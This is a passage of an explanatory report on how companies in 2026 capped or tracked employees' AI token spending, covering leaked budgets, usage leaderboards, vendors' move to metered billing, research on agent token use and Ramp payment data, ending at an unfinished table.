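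Accenture had been worrying about this for months. In June 404 Media published *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here*, based on leaked audio of an internal Accenture meeting. Justice Kwak, who leads the firm's strategy for AI agents, said that internal data showed "it's actually not our engineers that are driving the token consumption". Participants also discussed wasteful habits, such as using AI to turn PDF files into presentation slides. Most of the other companies focused on engineers and coding tools. Kwak was summarizing data that Accenture has not released, and a consulting firm employs many more non-engineers than a software company does. Still, the remark suggests that a cap on coding tools alone, like Uber's, would miss much of the AI use at some firms.

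### Leaderboards at Meta, Amazon and Salesforce

The best-known of the leaderboards that rewarded heavy use was "Claudeonomics", which a Meta employee built using company data. It covered more than 85,000 people, listed the 250 heaviest users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". According to The Information, employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. Meta engineers told Orosz that many developers ran an internal agent that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result, and that the people at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work. Meta took the leaderboard down within a day or two of The Information's report.

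Orosz estimated that those tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices. That is about $15 per million tokens, which looks too high, since Anthropic charged $5 per million for input to Claude Opus 4.6 and most of the tokens that agents use are input. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a lower estimate. It puts Meta's use in February at 70 trillion tokens a month and its spending at a minimum of about $50,000 a year per employee at list price. For 85,000 employees, that comes to about $4.25 billion a year, or roughly $5 per million tokens. Meta almost certainly pays less than list price, but Orosz thought the real cost for the 30 days could still exceed $100 million. At that rate, Meta would spend more than $1 billion a year.

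The number of tokens an employee uses is easy to measure, and it gives some indication of how keen that person is to try AI tools, at least until someone rewards it. Employees can then raise their count by finding more useful work for AI to do or, more easily, by leaving an agent running on a pointless task. The employer pays the same price for the tokens either way. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people are trying to hit it. Orosz compares token counts to the old practice of judging programmers by how many lines of code they wrote.

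In the spring, a small program on Salesforce employees' screens showed a minimum expected monthly spend of $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, an engineer there told Orosz. An engineer whose work needed only $100 of tokens would have to waste $70 to avoid attention. Developers asked the tools to build products unrelated to their jobs, and checked their colleagues' figures so that they could land slightly above the average. Salesforce also had upper limits of $250 on Claude Code and $170 on Cursor, but employees could exceed them by pressing a button. The November budgets, which came about seven months later, set a maximum for sales, customer-success and services staff, so they do not directly reverse the minimum for engineers.

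Fear of standing out had a similar effect at Microsoft, where an internal dashboard had shown the heaviest users since January. A software engineer told Orosz that they had no interest in reaching the top but did not want to appear to use AI too little. They asked the AI about documentation they could have read faster themselves, and had it build prototypes they then threw away. This effort may have been unnecessary. According to TNW, Business Insider found no meaningful link in the pay spreadsheet between AI spending and bonuses, raises or promotions, although that finding has the same weakness as the $300 median.

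Amazon and its employees gave different reasons for the end of its leaderboard, KiroRank. Amazon announced internally that the leaderboard had achieved its aim of encouraging people to use AI tools, 404 Media reported. Employees suspected that Amazon closed it because it was easy to cheat and encouraged expensive waste, and some of them admitted to cheating. One started cheating after a manager complained in a performance review that they were not using AI enough. This person automated large numbers of requests unrelated to their job and called maximising them "the most fun I've had at work", according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*.

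Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that a group of employees had built the tracker informally and that it "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake". That may well be true of the intention, but Dave Treadwell asked staff that same week not to use AI for its own sake, which suggests that some of them were doing so. Amazon continued to track tokens to measure costs.

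Shopify, an e-commerce company, built a leaderboard of employees' token use in 2025, and its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, looked into what the heaviest users were doing with their tokens. Anyone who had spent $1,000 on nothing would have had to explain it. The company later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. If an employee's spending jumps within a day, Shopify cuts off their access until they confirm that the jump was deliberate. Thawar told Orosz that this cutoff had caught runaway agents and exposed faults in Shopify's own systems. He has also found employees' cost per token more useful to look at than their total tokens used, because people with a high cost per token tended to be doing difficult work.

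### Four kinds of limit

A spending cap on each employee is the simplest control. It limits the company's monthly bill to the cap multiplied by the number of employees. Most people stay well below the cap, so it mainly affects the heaviest users, and it applies equally to someone doing valuable work and someone whose agent is stuck in a loop. Companies have tried to deal with this by varying the cap. At one publicly traded cybersecurity firm, Huang and colleagues found an allowance of $800 a month for junior staff and $1,600 to $4,000 for senior staff, with the most for data scientists. Employees who exceed their allowance have to talk to a manager, but they don't lose access.

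A team budget covers a group and lets managers decide who may spend the money. Microsoft's divisional targets are a mild version. One large US airline sets a token budget for each project as a share of the revenue the project should bring in, and the same money has to pay for travel and contractors. Team budgets let heavy users continue if the work justifies it, but people who share a budget can use up each other's money. Citi had this problem with its pooled AI credits and warned employees that those with heavier workloads drew more of them, according to Nolan (2026), in *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets*, a summary of 404 Media's reporting.

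Citi then switched off three costly models on 24 June: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In its email, the bank described them as "the primary driver of elevated enterprise consumption". It had moved from flat subscriptions to metered billing that month. Employees could still make as many requests as before within the pool, but each would cost less. The bank recommended GPT-5.3-Codex for simple questions and generating code, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for reasoning about the structure of a system. Microsoft took a gentler approach, keeping the expensive model available but changing the default. One travel-technology company did the same, making Sonnet the default Claude model in place of Opus, so employees who want Opus now have to select it.

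Removing a vendor's tool, as in Microsoft's Experiences and Devices division, is the bluntest of the four and the hardest to interpret. It ends payments under one contract, but the work usually moves to another product, so the saving depends on what that product costs. A company may also remove a tool for reasons unrelated to money. AT&T's limits on GitHub Copilot are a partial case because they applied only to some employees.

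Suppose that one person on a team of ten spends $5,000 a month on AI tools and the other nine spend $200 each, for a total of $6,800. A cap of $1,500 per person reduces the total to $3,300 and affects only the heavy user. Moving everyone to a model at half the price reduces it to $3,400 if they use the same number of tokens, but all ten get a weaker model. A team budget of $3,300 saves as much as the cap but lets the manager give the heavy user more by giving the others less. The best option depends on what the $5,000 was buying, which most of the companies said they didn't know.

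None of the four measures does much to limit spending that does not pass through an employee's account. TechRadar mentions an internal Amazon system that used Claude Sonnet to match details about authors with product listings. The system cost $1.8 million, far more than planned.

### Reading the leaked limits

The most serious gap in the leaks is total spending, for which they give few figures. Documents obtained by 404 Media include one case in which AI spending tripled to more than $15 million a month, but that total is hard to interpret without the number of users. Spending $15 million a month would come to $30,000 per engineer for 500 engineers, but only $1,000 for 15,000.

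A leaked memo that gives only the limit on each employee's AI use can also make a company look more frugal than it is. The travel-technology company that changed its default model has 1,500 employees and spends a little under $10 million a year on AI, while most of its staff have a default budget of $200 a month. If all 1,500 used the full $200, the total would be $3.6 million a year. Unless the default is much newer than the spending figure, people with larger budgets, which can reach tens of thousands of dollars a month, must account for most of the spending.

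There is almost no public data on how many people reach a limit. Huang and colleagues spoke to more than 50 companies and found that at many of them most employees did not come close. A team that piloted Salesforce's budgets spent less than its allowance. But some heavy users at a large US aerospace manufacturer used up a new $250 monthly limit in four days. Anthropic's documentation, which Huang and colleagues cite, puts average use of Claude Code at $150 to $250 per developer per month and says that 10 percent of users spend more than $30 a day. A developer at that average would exceed Accenture's $29 in the first week but use perhaps a tenth of Atlassian's $2,000. Forbes gave the same $150 to $250 range for a typical Uber engineer, so it may have taken the figures from Anthropic.

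Staff who run short of tokens can sometimes move their work elsewhere. Employees with a Microsoft 365 licence have unlimited use of its standard Copilot chatbot, and Huang and colleagues describe people who draft their ideas there before using metered tokens on Claude or Codex. A fall in metered spending may therefore partly reflect a move to a fixed-price product rather than less use of AI.

The named companies are also a poor sample of employers in general. Reporters hear about a limit when it is surprising or when an employee is annoyed enough to leak it, and a leak about Apple gets more attention than one about an insurer. Huang and colleagues argue that Meta and Uber were exceptional, because they combined poor incentives with little oversight, and that reports of a general crisis were exaggerated. Their interviews are the best available check on the headlines, but they have biases too.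 They met many of the companies at a Databricks conference, where attendees probably use AI more than most, and SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of AI companies' revenue to investors. Still, most of the companies they interviewed had a hard cap. These caps started at $250 a month and followed no agreed standard. Budgets at the software company Workday and the payments company Stripe were about $2,000.

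### Companies without a cap

Huang and colleagues give two likely reasons why some of the companies they met had no limit. At many banks, asset managers and other financial firms, employees could use only the tools in Microsoft's products, so there was little to limit. Other companies believed they were getting enough extra work to justify the cost. SemiAnalysis puts itself in this group. A handful of its employees spend thousands or tens of thousands of dollars a day, while others spend close to nothing.

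Databricks, the best-known example, had no cap for its engineers in June. One of its engineering leaders said that "tokenmaxxing still exists" there, according to TNW's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’*. Databricks also sells a tool that other companies use to monitor and cap their employees' AI spending, so it has some interest in showing that heavy use can be managed. The same article quotes Aaron Levie, chief executive of the file-storage company Box, as saying that Box never had leaderboards and so did not end up "incentivizing the wrong thing".

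Some companies have avoided caps for reasons other than confidence in the results. AI spending at Workato, a software company with 1,300 employees, rose sevenfold on the first day after Anthropic moved the company to metered billing in May. Its chief information officer, Carter Busse, told the Financial Times that "we created a monster". He still chose not to restrict access, and instead used his twice-weekly training sessions to teach employees ways to save money, such as using Anthropic's older and cheaper models by default. Jeetu Patel, president and chief product officer of the networking equipment maker Cisco, said that engineers wanted more tokens and that the company had to "figure out a way to fund it".

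Companies might pay for AI by cutting other spending. The German software company SAP froze most travel and hiring in July because of the cost of AI. An employee later told 404 Media that the freezes were still in force while SAP was introducing a new AI tool across the company. A count of companies that have capped employees' AI use would leave out SAP, although the cost of AI may have affected its staff more than a $2,000 wallet affected anyone at Atlassian.

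## Price lists and token measurements behind the rising bills

Companies limited their employees' use of AI while the average price of tokens was falling. Their bills rose because the number of tokens used grew faster than the price fell. Many companies also lost the flat-rate subscriptions that had protected them from per-token charges.

### Price and quantity

A metered bill is the average price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens. Bain published estimates of both in June. The consulting firm wrote that the cost of tokens fell by half between December 2024 and December 2025, while the number consumed "grew by 4.5 times". That wording has two possible meanings. If companies used 4.5 times as many tokens at the end of the year as at the start, their spending changed by a factor of

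0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25

Rogelberg gave the growth as 450 percent, which means 5.5 times as many tokens and a factor of

0.5 × 5.5 = 2.75

Spending more than doubled on either reading. But the estimates stop in December 2025, the month Uber's engineers got Claude Code, so they describe the year before the overruns. Growth in 2026 seems to have been much faster. Jue Wang of Bain described costs doubling about every two months, a pace that would multiply a bill by 64 in a year. A finance department that extended the 2025 trend would have budgeted about two and a half times the previous year's spending and could still have run out by spring.

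Some other widely published figures are less consistent. Rogelberg cites an index from the data company Silicon Data showing that the price of a token has fallen by more than 90 percent since 2023 and spending on language models has doubled since late 2025. Those changes cover different periods, so they can't usefully be multiplied. The Next Web's *Token prices fell 98%. Enterprise AI bills tripled* adds that each developer now uses 18.6 times as many tokens. At 2 percent of the old price, a tripled bill requires 150 times as many tokens. An 18.6-fold rise per developer would produce that only if the number of developers had grown eightfold. With the same number of developers, the bill would have fallen by more than 60 percent. The three figures probably describe different companies or different periods.

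Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, said in May that monthly use of its AI products had risen sevenfold in a year to 3.2 quadrillion tokens, Transport Topics reported. Token prices would have to fall by 86 percent to keep total spending flat after a sevenfold increase in use. Pichai's total includes consumer products, so it does not measure what businesses bought.

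### Cheaper models and the newest models

The average price combines two trends. The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly, because vendors keep releasing cheaper models that match older, more expensive ones. The price of the most capable model on sale has moved up and down.

Anthropic's models are a clear example of the first trend. In early October, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. In the test results published with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Opus 5.5 scores higher than Fable 5.1 on 11 of the 12 measures that cover both models, and 0.3 points lower on the other. A customer could therefore get at least the same ability for 40 percent of the price per token. However, Anthropic chose the tests, and most of the scores come from each model's highest effort setting,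 where one model may use many more tokens than another. The saving on a real task could be larger or smaller than 60 percent.

Prices have not fallen steadily for customers who always want the best model. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, which it released in 2025, and $5 for Opus 4.6 in April 2026. The price of its top model then rose to $10 with Fable 5.1 and fell to $8 with Fable 5.2 in November. An engineering team that moved from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.2 during the year therefore paid 60 percent more per input token.

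OpenAI's top price rose further. GPT-5 cost $1.25 for input and $10 for output when Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran it on programming tasks for *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* In September 2026 OpenAI charged $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. The same price list included GPT-6 Luna, a small model that cost one hundredth as much as Astra, so the choice of model could affect a company's bill more than a year of price changes. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the prices for late November.

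| Model | When the price applied | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Still on sale in October 2026 | $15 | $75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | October 2026 | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-5 | During Bai and colleagues' tests | $1.25 | $10 |
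| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | $2 | $10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Until 30 November 2026 | $2 | $10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | From 1 December 2026 | $4 | $20 |

The last two rows show another reason a budget can go wrong. Google Cloud offered two of its Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, at half price through a promotion that ended on 30 November. A company that uses either model will pay twice as much for the same usage in December. Google plans to end a similar promotion on three of its cheaper Flash models at the end of the year.

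Bain gives three reasons why the cost of a task has often stayed flat while model prices fell. Customers move to a new Claude or GPT when it appears instead of saving money by keeping the old model. Agents take on longer tasks that need more tokens, and teams that find one use for agents soon find many more. The FinOps Foundation, an industry group for people who manage technology costs, also says that prices have fallen mainly for basic models and more slowly than before.

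A model with more expensive tokens does not always cost more to use. OpenAI charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, and two and a half times as much for GPT-6 Astra. But the testing firm Artificial Analysis, quoted in Willison (2026), found that the two models cost about the same to run on its index of coding agents, where Astra scored two points higher. If both used a similar mix of input and output, Astra needed about 40 percent as many tokens. That is consistent with OpenAI's claim that it trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. A company that compares only price lists could therefore choose the wrong model.

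### The move to metered billing

List prices matter little to a company on a flat subscription, but in the spring of 2026 vendors began to withdraw those subscriptions from business customers. Anthropic changed its Enterprise plan first. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Hiked the Price for Power Users*, citing The Information, reported that businesses had paid a flat monthly price of as much as $200 for each user, with an allotment of cheaper tokens built in. Under the new terms they paid $20 per user and a separate charge for everything their staff used. Tarre (2026), *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing*, added that business staff who did not need Claude Code paid $10, and that customers had to commit to a monthly amount that Anthropic estimated for them. If customers owe that amount regardless of use, a spending cap that pushes use below it saves them no more money.

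By November Anthropic had replaced these products with a single type of seat. The fee covers only access, and the customer pays for every token at the rates Anthropic charges software developers, according to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* Companies on older contracts move to the new terms when they renew. Because seats run for a year, a company that renewed just before the April change might keep its flat fee until the spring of 2027. Staggered renewals would help explain why companies were surprised at different times, and more may be surprised later.

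Large customers also have no automatic stop on their spending. A company that buys its plan online pays for usage credits in advance, and when they run out, everybody loses access until someone buys more. A company that buys through Anthropic's sales team, which requires at least 50 seats according to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*, gets a monthly invoice for what its staff used. Both kinds of customer can set a limit for the whole organisation or for one person. For companies with such limits, Anthropic shows administrators how many people have reached their limit and how many working days they have lost to it, figures that the leaked memos lack.

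GitHub announced new billing for Copilot on 27 April and introduced it on 1 June. Copilot plans had counted "premium requests", and GitHub (2026) admitted that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the customer the same. Each seat now includes credits equal to its price, which is $19 a month for the Business plan and $39 for Enterprise. Tokens use up the credits at published rates, while simple code completion remains free. Administrators can pool credits across the company and decide whether to pay for more once the pool is empty. GitHub also removed a feature that had moved people to a cheaper model when they ran out, so customers must now pay for more credits or stop.

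GitHub's plan prices had not changed, but a Copilot Enterprise user whose agents consume $1,000 of tokens in a month now costs the employer $39 for the seat and up to $961 more, depending on how much of the pooled allowance colleagues leave unused. Citi moved to metered billing in June and responded by switching off three expensive models.

GitHub gave existing customers extra credits for June, July and August, raising the monthly allowance to $30 per Business seat and $70 per Enterprise seat. When the extra credits ended, the allowance for a company with 10,000 Enterprise seats fell from $700,000 in August to $390,000 in September. If its staff had been using the whole allowance and carried on as before, its bill rose by $310,000 a month even though prices had not changed.

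Microsoft's Copilot Cowork also adds a usage charge to its monthly licence, and OpenAI now publishes token rates for business use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's product lead for ChatGPT compared an unlimited AI plan to an unlimited electricity plan and said it does not work, according to the FinOps Foundation. In June the Financial Times quoted Sam Altman as saying cost had become a "huge issue" for customers in 2026, after they had been happy with their spending the year before. This shift coincided with the billing changes, although agents were also spreading in the same months.

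### Whether flat subscriptions were a subsidy

Workato's spending rose sevenfold on its first day of metered billing from Anthropic, which is the clearest measurement of the effect of metering. Its employees can hardly have done seven times as much work overnight, so nearly all of the rise must have come from an increase in the price Workato paid per token, which could happen even if Anthropic's list prices stayed the same.

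Workato's Carter Busse concluded that vendors had been "subsidising all of our usage". That is true in the sense that they charged less than the list price, but the sevenfold rise does not prove that Anthropic sold tokens for less than they cost to produce. If tokens with a list price of $7 had cost Workato $1 under its subscription, Anthropic would have lost money only if producing them cost more than $1, or about 14 percent of the list price. For Simon Willison, who used about $1,000 of tokens on a $100 plan, the threshold is 10 percent.

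Anthropic does not publish its production costs by model, but its price list gives a rough clue. It sells the same models at half price to customers who can wait for their answers. If it does not lose money on those sales, they cost it at most 50 percent of the list price. That limit is well above 14 percent, and work that can wait is cheaper to serve because it can use idle computers. The discount therefore does not show whether Anthropic makes or loses money on Workato.

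GitHub's evidence is stronger because it described its own costs. It wrote that it had "absorbed much of the escalating inference cost" of long agent sessions, meaning the cost of running the models. GitHub was defending a price rise, so it had reason to stress its costs. But Copilot also offers other companies' models, which GitHub presumably pays for, so large losses on its heaviest users are plausible.

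Light users may have paid for some of the heavy use. Bain reports that the top 5 percent of users in a company often consume more tokens than the other 95 percent combined. If 100 employees each have a $100 subscription, and five use $1,000 of tokens each while the rest use $20 each, the company pays $10,000 for tokens with a list price of $6,900, even though the five heavy users look heavily subsidised. Workato's figure covers the whole company, so its own light users cannot account for the gap, though light use at Anthropic's other customers might have. The best-supported conclusion is that heavy users paid far less than list price and that GitHub carried part of the cost. Whether Anthropic lost money on its business subscriptions is unproven.

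### How repeated context adds up

Metering exposed companies to the cost of repeated context, which an agent sends again at every step. If the starting context and each later addition are all *k* tokens long, the total input over *n* steps is

*k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

With 2,000 new tokens per step and 100 steps, the input totals 2,000 × 5,050, or 10.1 million tokens. Without prompt caching, it would cost $80.80 at the November price of $8 per million tokens for both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and $20.20 on GPT-6.2 Sol. Only 200,000 of those tokens are new material, and the other 98 percent are repetition. Sending the new material just once would cost $1.60 on the more expensive models.

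Session length therefore matters more than the number of tasks. Doubling a session from 100 to 200 steps almost quadruples the input, to 40.2 million tokens, and the consulting firm BCG gives clients the same rule of thumb. Splitting the 100 steps into two sessions of 50 halves the input to 5.1 million tokens, if the second session doesn't need the history of the first. An employee who leaves one conversation open all day can cost several times as much as a colleague who does similar work in short sessions.

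Google Cloud states in its pricing notes for the Live API, a service for spoken and video conversations, that it processes and bills the tokens from past turns again in every new turn, up to a maximum context size. The formula's result of $80.80 is an upper estimate for this example, not a typical bill, because real agents' steps vary in length, some programs shorten old context, and prompt caching makes repeated text much cheaper.

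### The study behind "1,000 times more tokens"

Bloomberg reported in June, in a story reprinted by Transport Topics, that agents use 1,000 times more tokens than more basic tasks. The figure comes from Bai and colleagues, who are researchers at the universities of Michigan and Texas, Stanford, MIT, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI and All Hands AI. All Hands AI makes OpenHands, the agent they tested.

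They gave the agent 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source programs with tests that check each fix. The agent attempted every task four times with each of eight models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2 and three versions of Claude Sonnet, for a total of 16,000 runs. It carried the full conversation forward unchanged from step to step, as the formula assumes.

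On average, the repairs took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a code-reasoning problem that a model answers in one round, and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. The "1,000 times" in the paper's summary is a rounded version of these results. The researchers did not compare an agent and a chatbot on the same job. Part of the gap reflects the size of the work, because repairing a fault in a large program is a bigger task than answering a question about a few lines of code.

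The FinOps Foundation gives a far lower figure of five to thirty times as many tokens as an equivalent chat. Differences in task length could explain the gap between the two estimates. If every step adds the same amount of text, a task of *n* steps uses *n*(*n* + 1)/2 times the input of a single request. That is 28 times for seven steps and 990 times for 44. The term "agent" covers both short errands and long repairs, so no single multiplier will be right for a company that uses agents for both.

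The Bloomberg story attributed the high consumption to agents that "continue to soak up computing power in the background". Bai and colleagues found a more specific cause in the input, which grew as the agent kept resending the same material. They call this growth exponential, but with steps of similar size it is quadratic, which is still enough to produce the totals they measured. In one run with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they traced in detail, the repeated text added a steady base cost through 31 rounds, and the cost jumped when the agent opened new files, ran tests or wrote a long passage.

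Many of the tokens did not improve the results. When the researchers ranked the four attempts at each task by cost, success rose a little from the cheapest attempt to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, the agent reopened and re-edited the same files more often. With the less economical models, around half of all file operations were repeats. This comparison shows only a correlation, since an agent that takes a wrong turn will both use more tokens and fail more often, but it does not support the idea that a high token count indicates good work.

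Models also used very different numbers of tokens on the same tasks. On average, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models ranked in much the same order on the 230 tasks that all eight solved, so the difference does not come from some models solving harder problems. On the 100 tasks that none of them solved, GPT-5 used less than half a million tokens more than on the tasks they all solved, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more. None of the models could reliably detect when to give up.

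### Predicting what a task will cost

Variation in token use may matter more for budgeting than the average. Bai and colleagues found that the same model could use up to 30 times as many tokens on one run of a task as on another. On average, the most expensive of four attempts cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

Experts had sorted the tasks by how long a programmer would need, but their estimates only partly predicted token use. Longer tasks tended to use more tokens, but about 7 percent of those expected to take under 15 minutes used more than the average task expected to take over an hour. A manager who approves agents only for quick fixes will therefore still get some large bills.

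The researchers also asked each agent to inspect the program and estimate its own token use before starting. The best correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, where 1 is perfect, so the estimates accounted for at most about 15 percent of the variation. Every model underestimated its use, especially of input tokens. Two older versions of Claude Sonnet spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the job, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6 percent as much. The estimates might help flag an unusually large task, but they are too inaccurate to serve as price quotes.

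A small trial run works better, according to *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026). Smékal, a researcher at Stanford, took five tasks from the same collection and wrote twelve descriptions of each, ranging from a full specification to a raw error log. The Kimi K3 model attempted every version 15 times at each of three levels of "thinking effort", a setting that controls how much text a model writes to itself before acting, for a total of 2,700 runs. Predictions for a task based only on the other four were typically off by 161 percent. One trial run of the task, costing 11 cents, reduced the error to 36 percent, and ten runs reduced it to 25 percent. The study covered only five tasks and one model, but the result suggests that companies should measure a sample of their own work rather than rely on a general multiplier.

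Smékal mainly asked how far employees can control costs by how they write requests. Cutting a full specification down to a short description of what the user wanted raised spending by 29.7 percent, with increases ranging from 13 to 115 percent depending on the task. Thinking effort had a much bigger effect. The average run cost 12 cents at the lowest setting and 56 cents at the highest. On four of the five tasks, the model succeeded at least 98 percent of the time over all settings combined. This means it succeeded at least 94 percent of the time at the lowest setting, so higher settings could have added at most six percentage points. Harder tasks might justify the expense. A company that leaves the setting at maximum for everything will probably waste more money that way than through its employees' careless requests.

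The two studies differ on which tokens cost the most. Bai and colleagues found that repeated input dominated the bill for Claude Sonnet 4.5, even with caching. In Smékal's runs, output made up only 2.7 percent of the tokens but 51.1 percent of the cost, because 96.3 percent of the input was cached and billed at a low rate. The findings can both be right, since the split depends on the vendor's prices and on how well caching works.

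Neither study alone explains why companies exceeded their annual budgets. In Smékal's runs, repeating the same job typically changed the cost by about a third in either direction. Over 1,000 such jobs, these random differences largely cancel out, leaving an error of about 1 percent in the average cost. They can make a cost estimate badly wrong for one job, or for one employee with a small monthly cap. A company-wide overrun of several times the budget must have a different cause, such as more people using agents, longer tasks, more expensive models or a new contract.

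### The Jevons paradox

Economists have also suggested that low prices themselves caused the higher spending. In 1865 the British economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption had soared even though James Watt's steam engine used coal more efficiently. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, applied the idea to tokens, writing that as they get cheaper, companies "don't spend less but instead run more AI agents", Rogelberg reported.

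The paradox requires demand to be very responsive to price. If the price falls by half, a customer must buy more than twice as much before total spending rises. If it falls by 90 percent, the customer must buy more than ten times as much. Economists call this responsiveness the elasticity of demand, and the paradox requires an elasticity above 1. If the lower price had caused all of the growth, Bain's figures would imply an elasticity of about 2.2 or 2.5, depending on how one reads "4.5 times".

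Falling token prices almost certainly did not cause all of the growth in token use. The models sold in December 2025 could do far more than those sold a year earlier, so companies would have bought more tokens even at the old price. Balaji Krishnamurthy, Uber's finance chief, attributed the company's overrun to the new models' abilities and did not mention cheap tokens. Employers were also pressing staff to use AI through leaderboards and performance reviews, which raised demand regardless of price.

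Under a flat subscription, an extra token costs the employee and the employer nothing until the plan's limit, so a lower list price gives neither of them a reason to use more. When the company moves to metered billing, the price of an extra token rises from zero to the full rate, so its bill can multiply even in a month when the list price is falling. Workato's spending rose because the price it paid went up, which is close to the opposite of what Jevons described.

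Growth in the use of agents may be causing some of the measured fall in token prices, rather than the other way round. Vendors charge much less for stored context than for new text or output, and agents use a great deal of stored context. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, costs $4 per million tokens for new input, $20 for output and $0.20 for stored input. A chat with equal amounts of new input and output costs an average of $12 per million tokens. An agent session with 95 percent stored input, 2 percent new input and 3 percent output costs an average of 87 cents, ignoring the small charge for storing the text. If a company switched from chats to agents, its average price per token would fall by 93 percent even if list prices stayed the same. Any index that averages over all the tokens customers buy will therefore record some of the growth in agents as a fall in price.

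Uber is a partial counterexample to the paradox, since its total spending stayed broadly stable while its cost per token fell. Cheaper tokens need not raise a company's bill if it watches its spending. However, Uber had limits at the time, which may have held back growth. For the wider market, Goldman Sachs analysts predicted in May that agents would increase token consumption 24-fold by 2030, according to the Financial Times. Spending would then stay level only if the average price per token fell by about 96 percent.

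A better test would use a price change that leaves the model and the form of billing the same. Google made such a change on 1 December, when it doubled the effective price of Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon. If the elasticity is above 1, customers will cut their use of those models by more than half and spend less on them in total. But some will switch to a rival's model, so the test would exaggerate how strongly demand for AI as a whole responds to price.

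## Payment data, surveys and AI vendors' revenue

Most US businesses that pay for AI spend very little on it. A small group of heavy users accounted for most of the spending in 2026. The best evidence for this comes from Ramp, which supplies corporate cards and pays invoices for more than 85,000 US businesses. Its economists count what those businesses pay AI vendors, so the figures do not depend on leaks or on executives' willingness to talk. The records run through October, which is long enough to check whether demand fell as the limits spread.

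### The $7,500 figure

In June the press reported that the companies most enthusiastic about AI were spending about $7,500 per employee per month on it. The figure comes from Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), which gives $7,449 for the top 1 percent of firms ranked by AI spending per employee. Landymore presented it as an average, but it is the median of that group, so half of those firms spent more. The ranking leaves out firms that paid nothing for AI. *By every measure, U.S. companies are winning on AI adoption* (Bove, 2026) put the share of firms that did pay at 50.6 percent. Ramp's sample had just over 70,000 firms at the time, so the top 1 percent was probably about 350 companies.

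Ramp adds up what a firm spends on AI subscriptions, coding agents and tokens, then divides the total by its number of employees. The total may include tokens used by the firm's products. Suppose a start-up with ten employees sells an automated customer-service system and buys $75,000 of tokens a month to run it. It would appear in the data at $7,500 per employee a month, even if its staff hardly used AI. Ramp's figure therefore can't be compared directly with Uber's $1,500 cap, which covers only what employees spend on coding tools.

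Such start-ups may be common in the top group. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, describes the 1 percent of businesses that spend most as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Among all firms that pay for AI, venture-backed ones spend a median of $76 per employee per month and those owned by private-equity funds spend $7, according to TechInformed.

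### What a typical firm spends

The median firm paying for AI spent $11.38 per employee in the June release, or about the price of one chatbot subscription for every two employees. A simplified example shows how far that can be from the average. Imagine 100 firms with 100 employees each. One spends $7,500 per employee per month, nine spend $600 and ninety spend $11. The mean is

(7,500 + 9 × 600 + 90 × 11)/100 = $138.90

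Ninety of the 100 firms spend less than a tenth of that. The heaviest user pays 54 percent of the total, and if it doubled its spending, the mean would rise to $213.90 while the median stayed at $11. Real spending is even more concentrated. In Ramp's data, 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic receive. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports an average AI contract of $1 million, which is likewise a poor guide to what most firms signed. The pay spreadsheet at Microsoft suggests that spending is also concentrated within companies.

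Even the median overstates what a typical business spends, because it leaves out the firms that buy no AI. By October, 56.8 percent of the businesses on Ramp were paying for it. Counting the other 43.2 percent as spending zero would put the median firm at about the 12th percentile of spending among those that pay.

Ramp's customers may also be unusually keen on AI. TechInformed compares Ramp's adoption rate of 56 percent in July with 22 percent in a US Census Bureau survey that asks businesses whether they use AI in any function. Ramp argues that surveys miss some use, and that its own figures are probably too low because employees also use free tools and personal accounts. Those omissions are unlikely to matter much for budgets, since free accounts can't push a company over its budget.

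The median, however, gives every firm equal weight, so a ten-person agency counts as much as a retailer with a million staff. Large AI bills can therefore be rare among businesses and still affect many employees.

### Spending from May to October

Ramp's monthly figures show no general decline in AI spending. The later figures in the table include payments that reached Ramp after it first published each month's result. The later September figure is derived from the 9 percent rise that Kharazian reported for October.

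| Month in 2026 | Top 1 percent, earlier figure | Top 1 percent, later figure | Top 10 percent | Median firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
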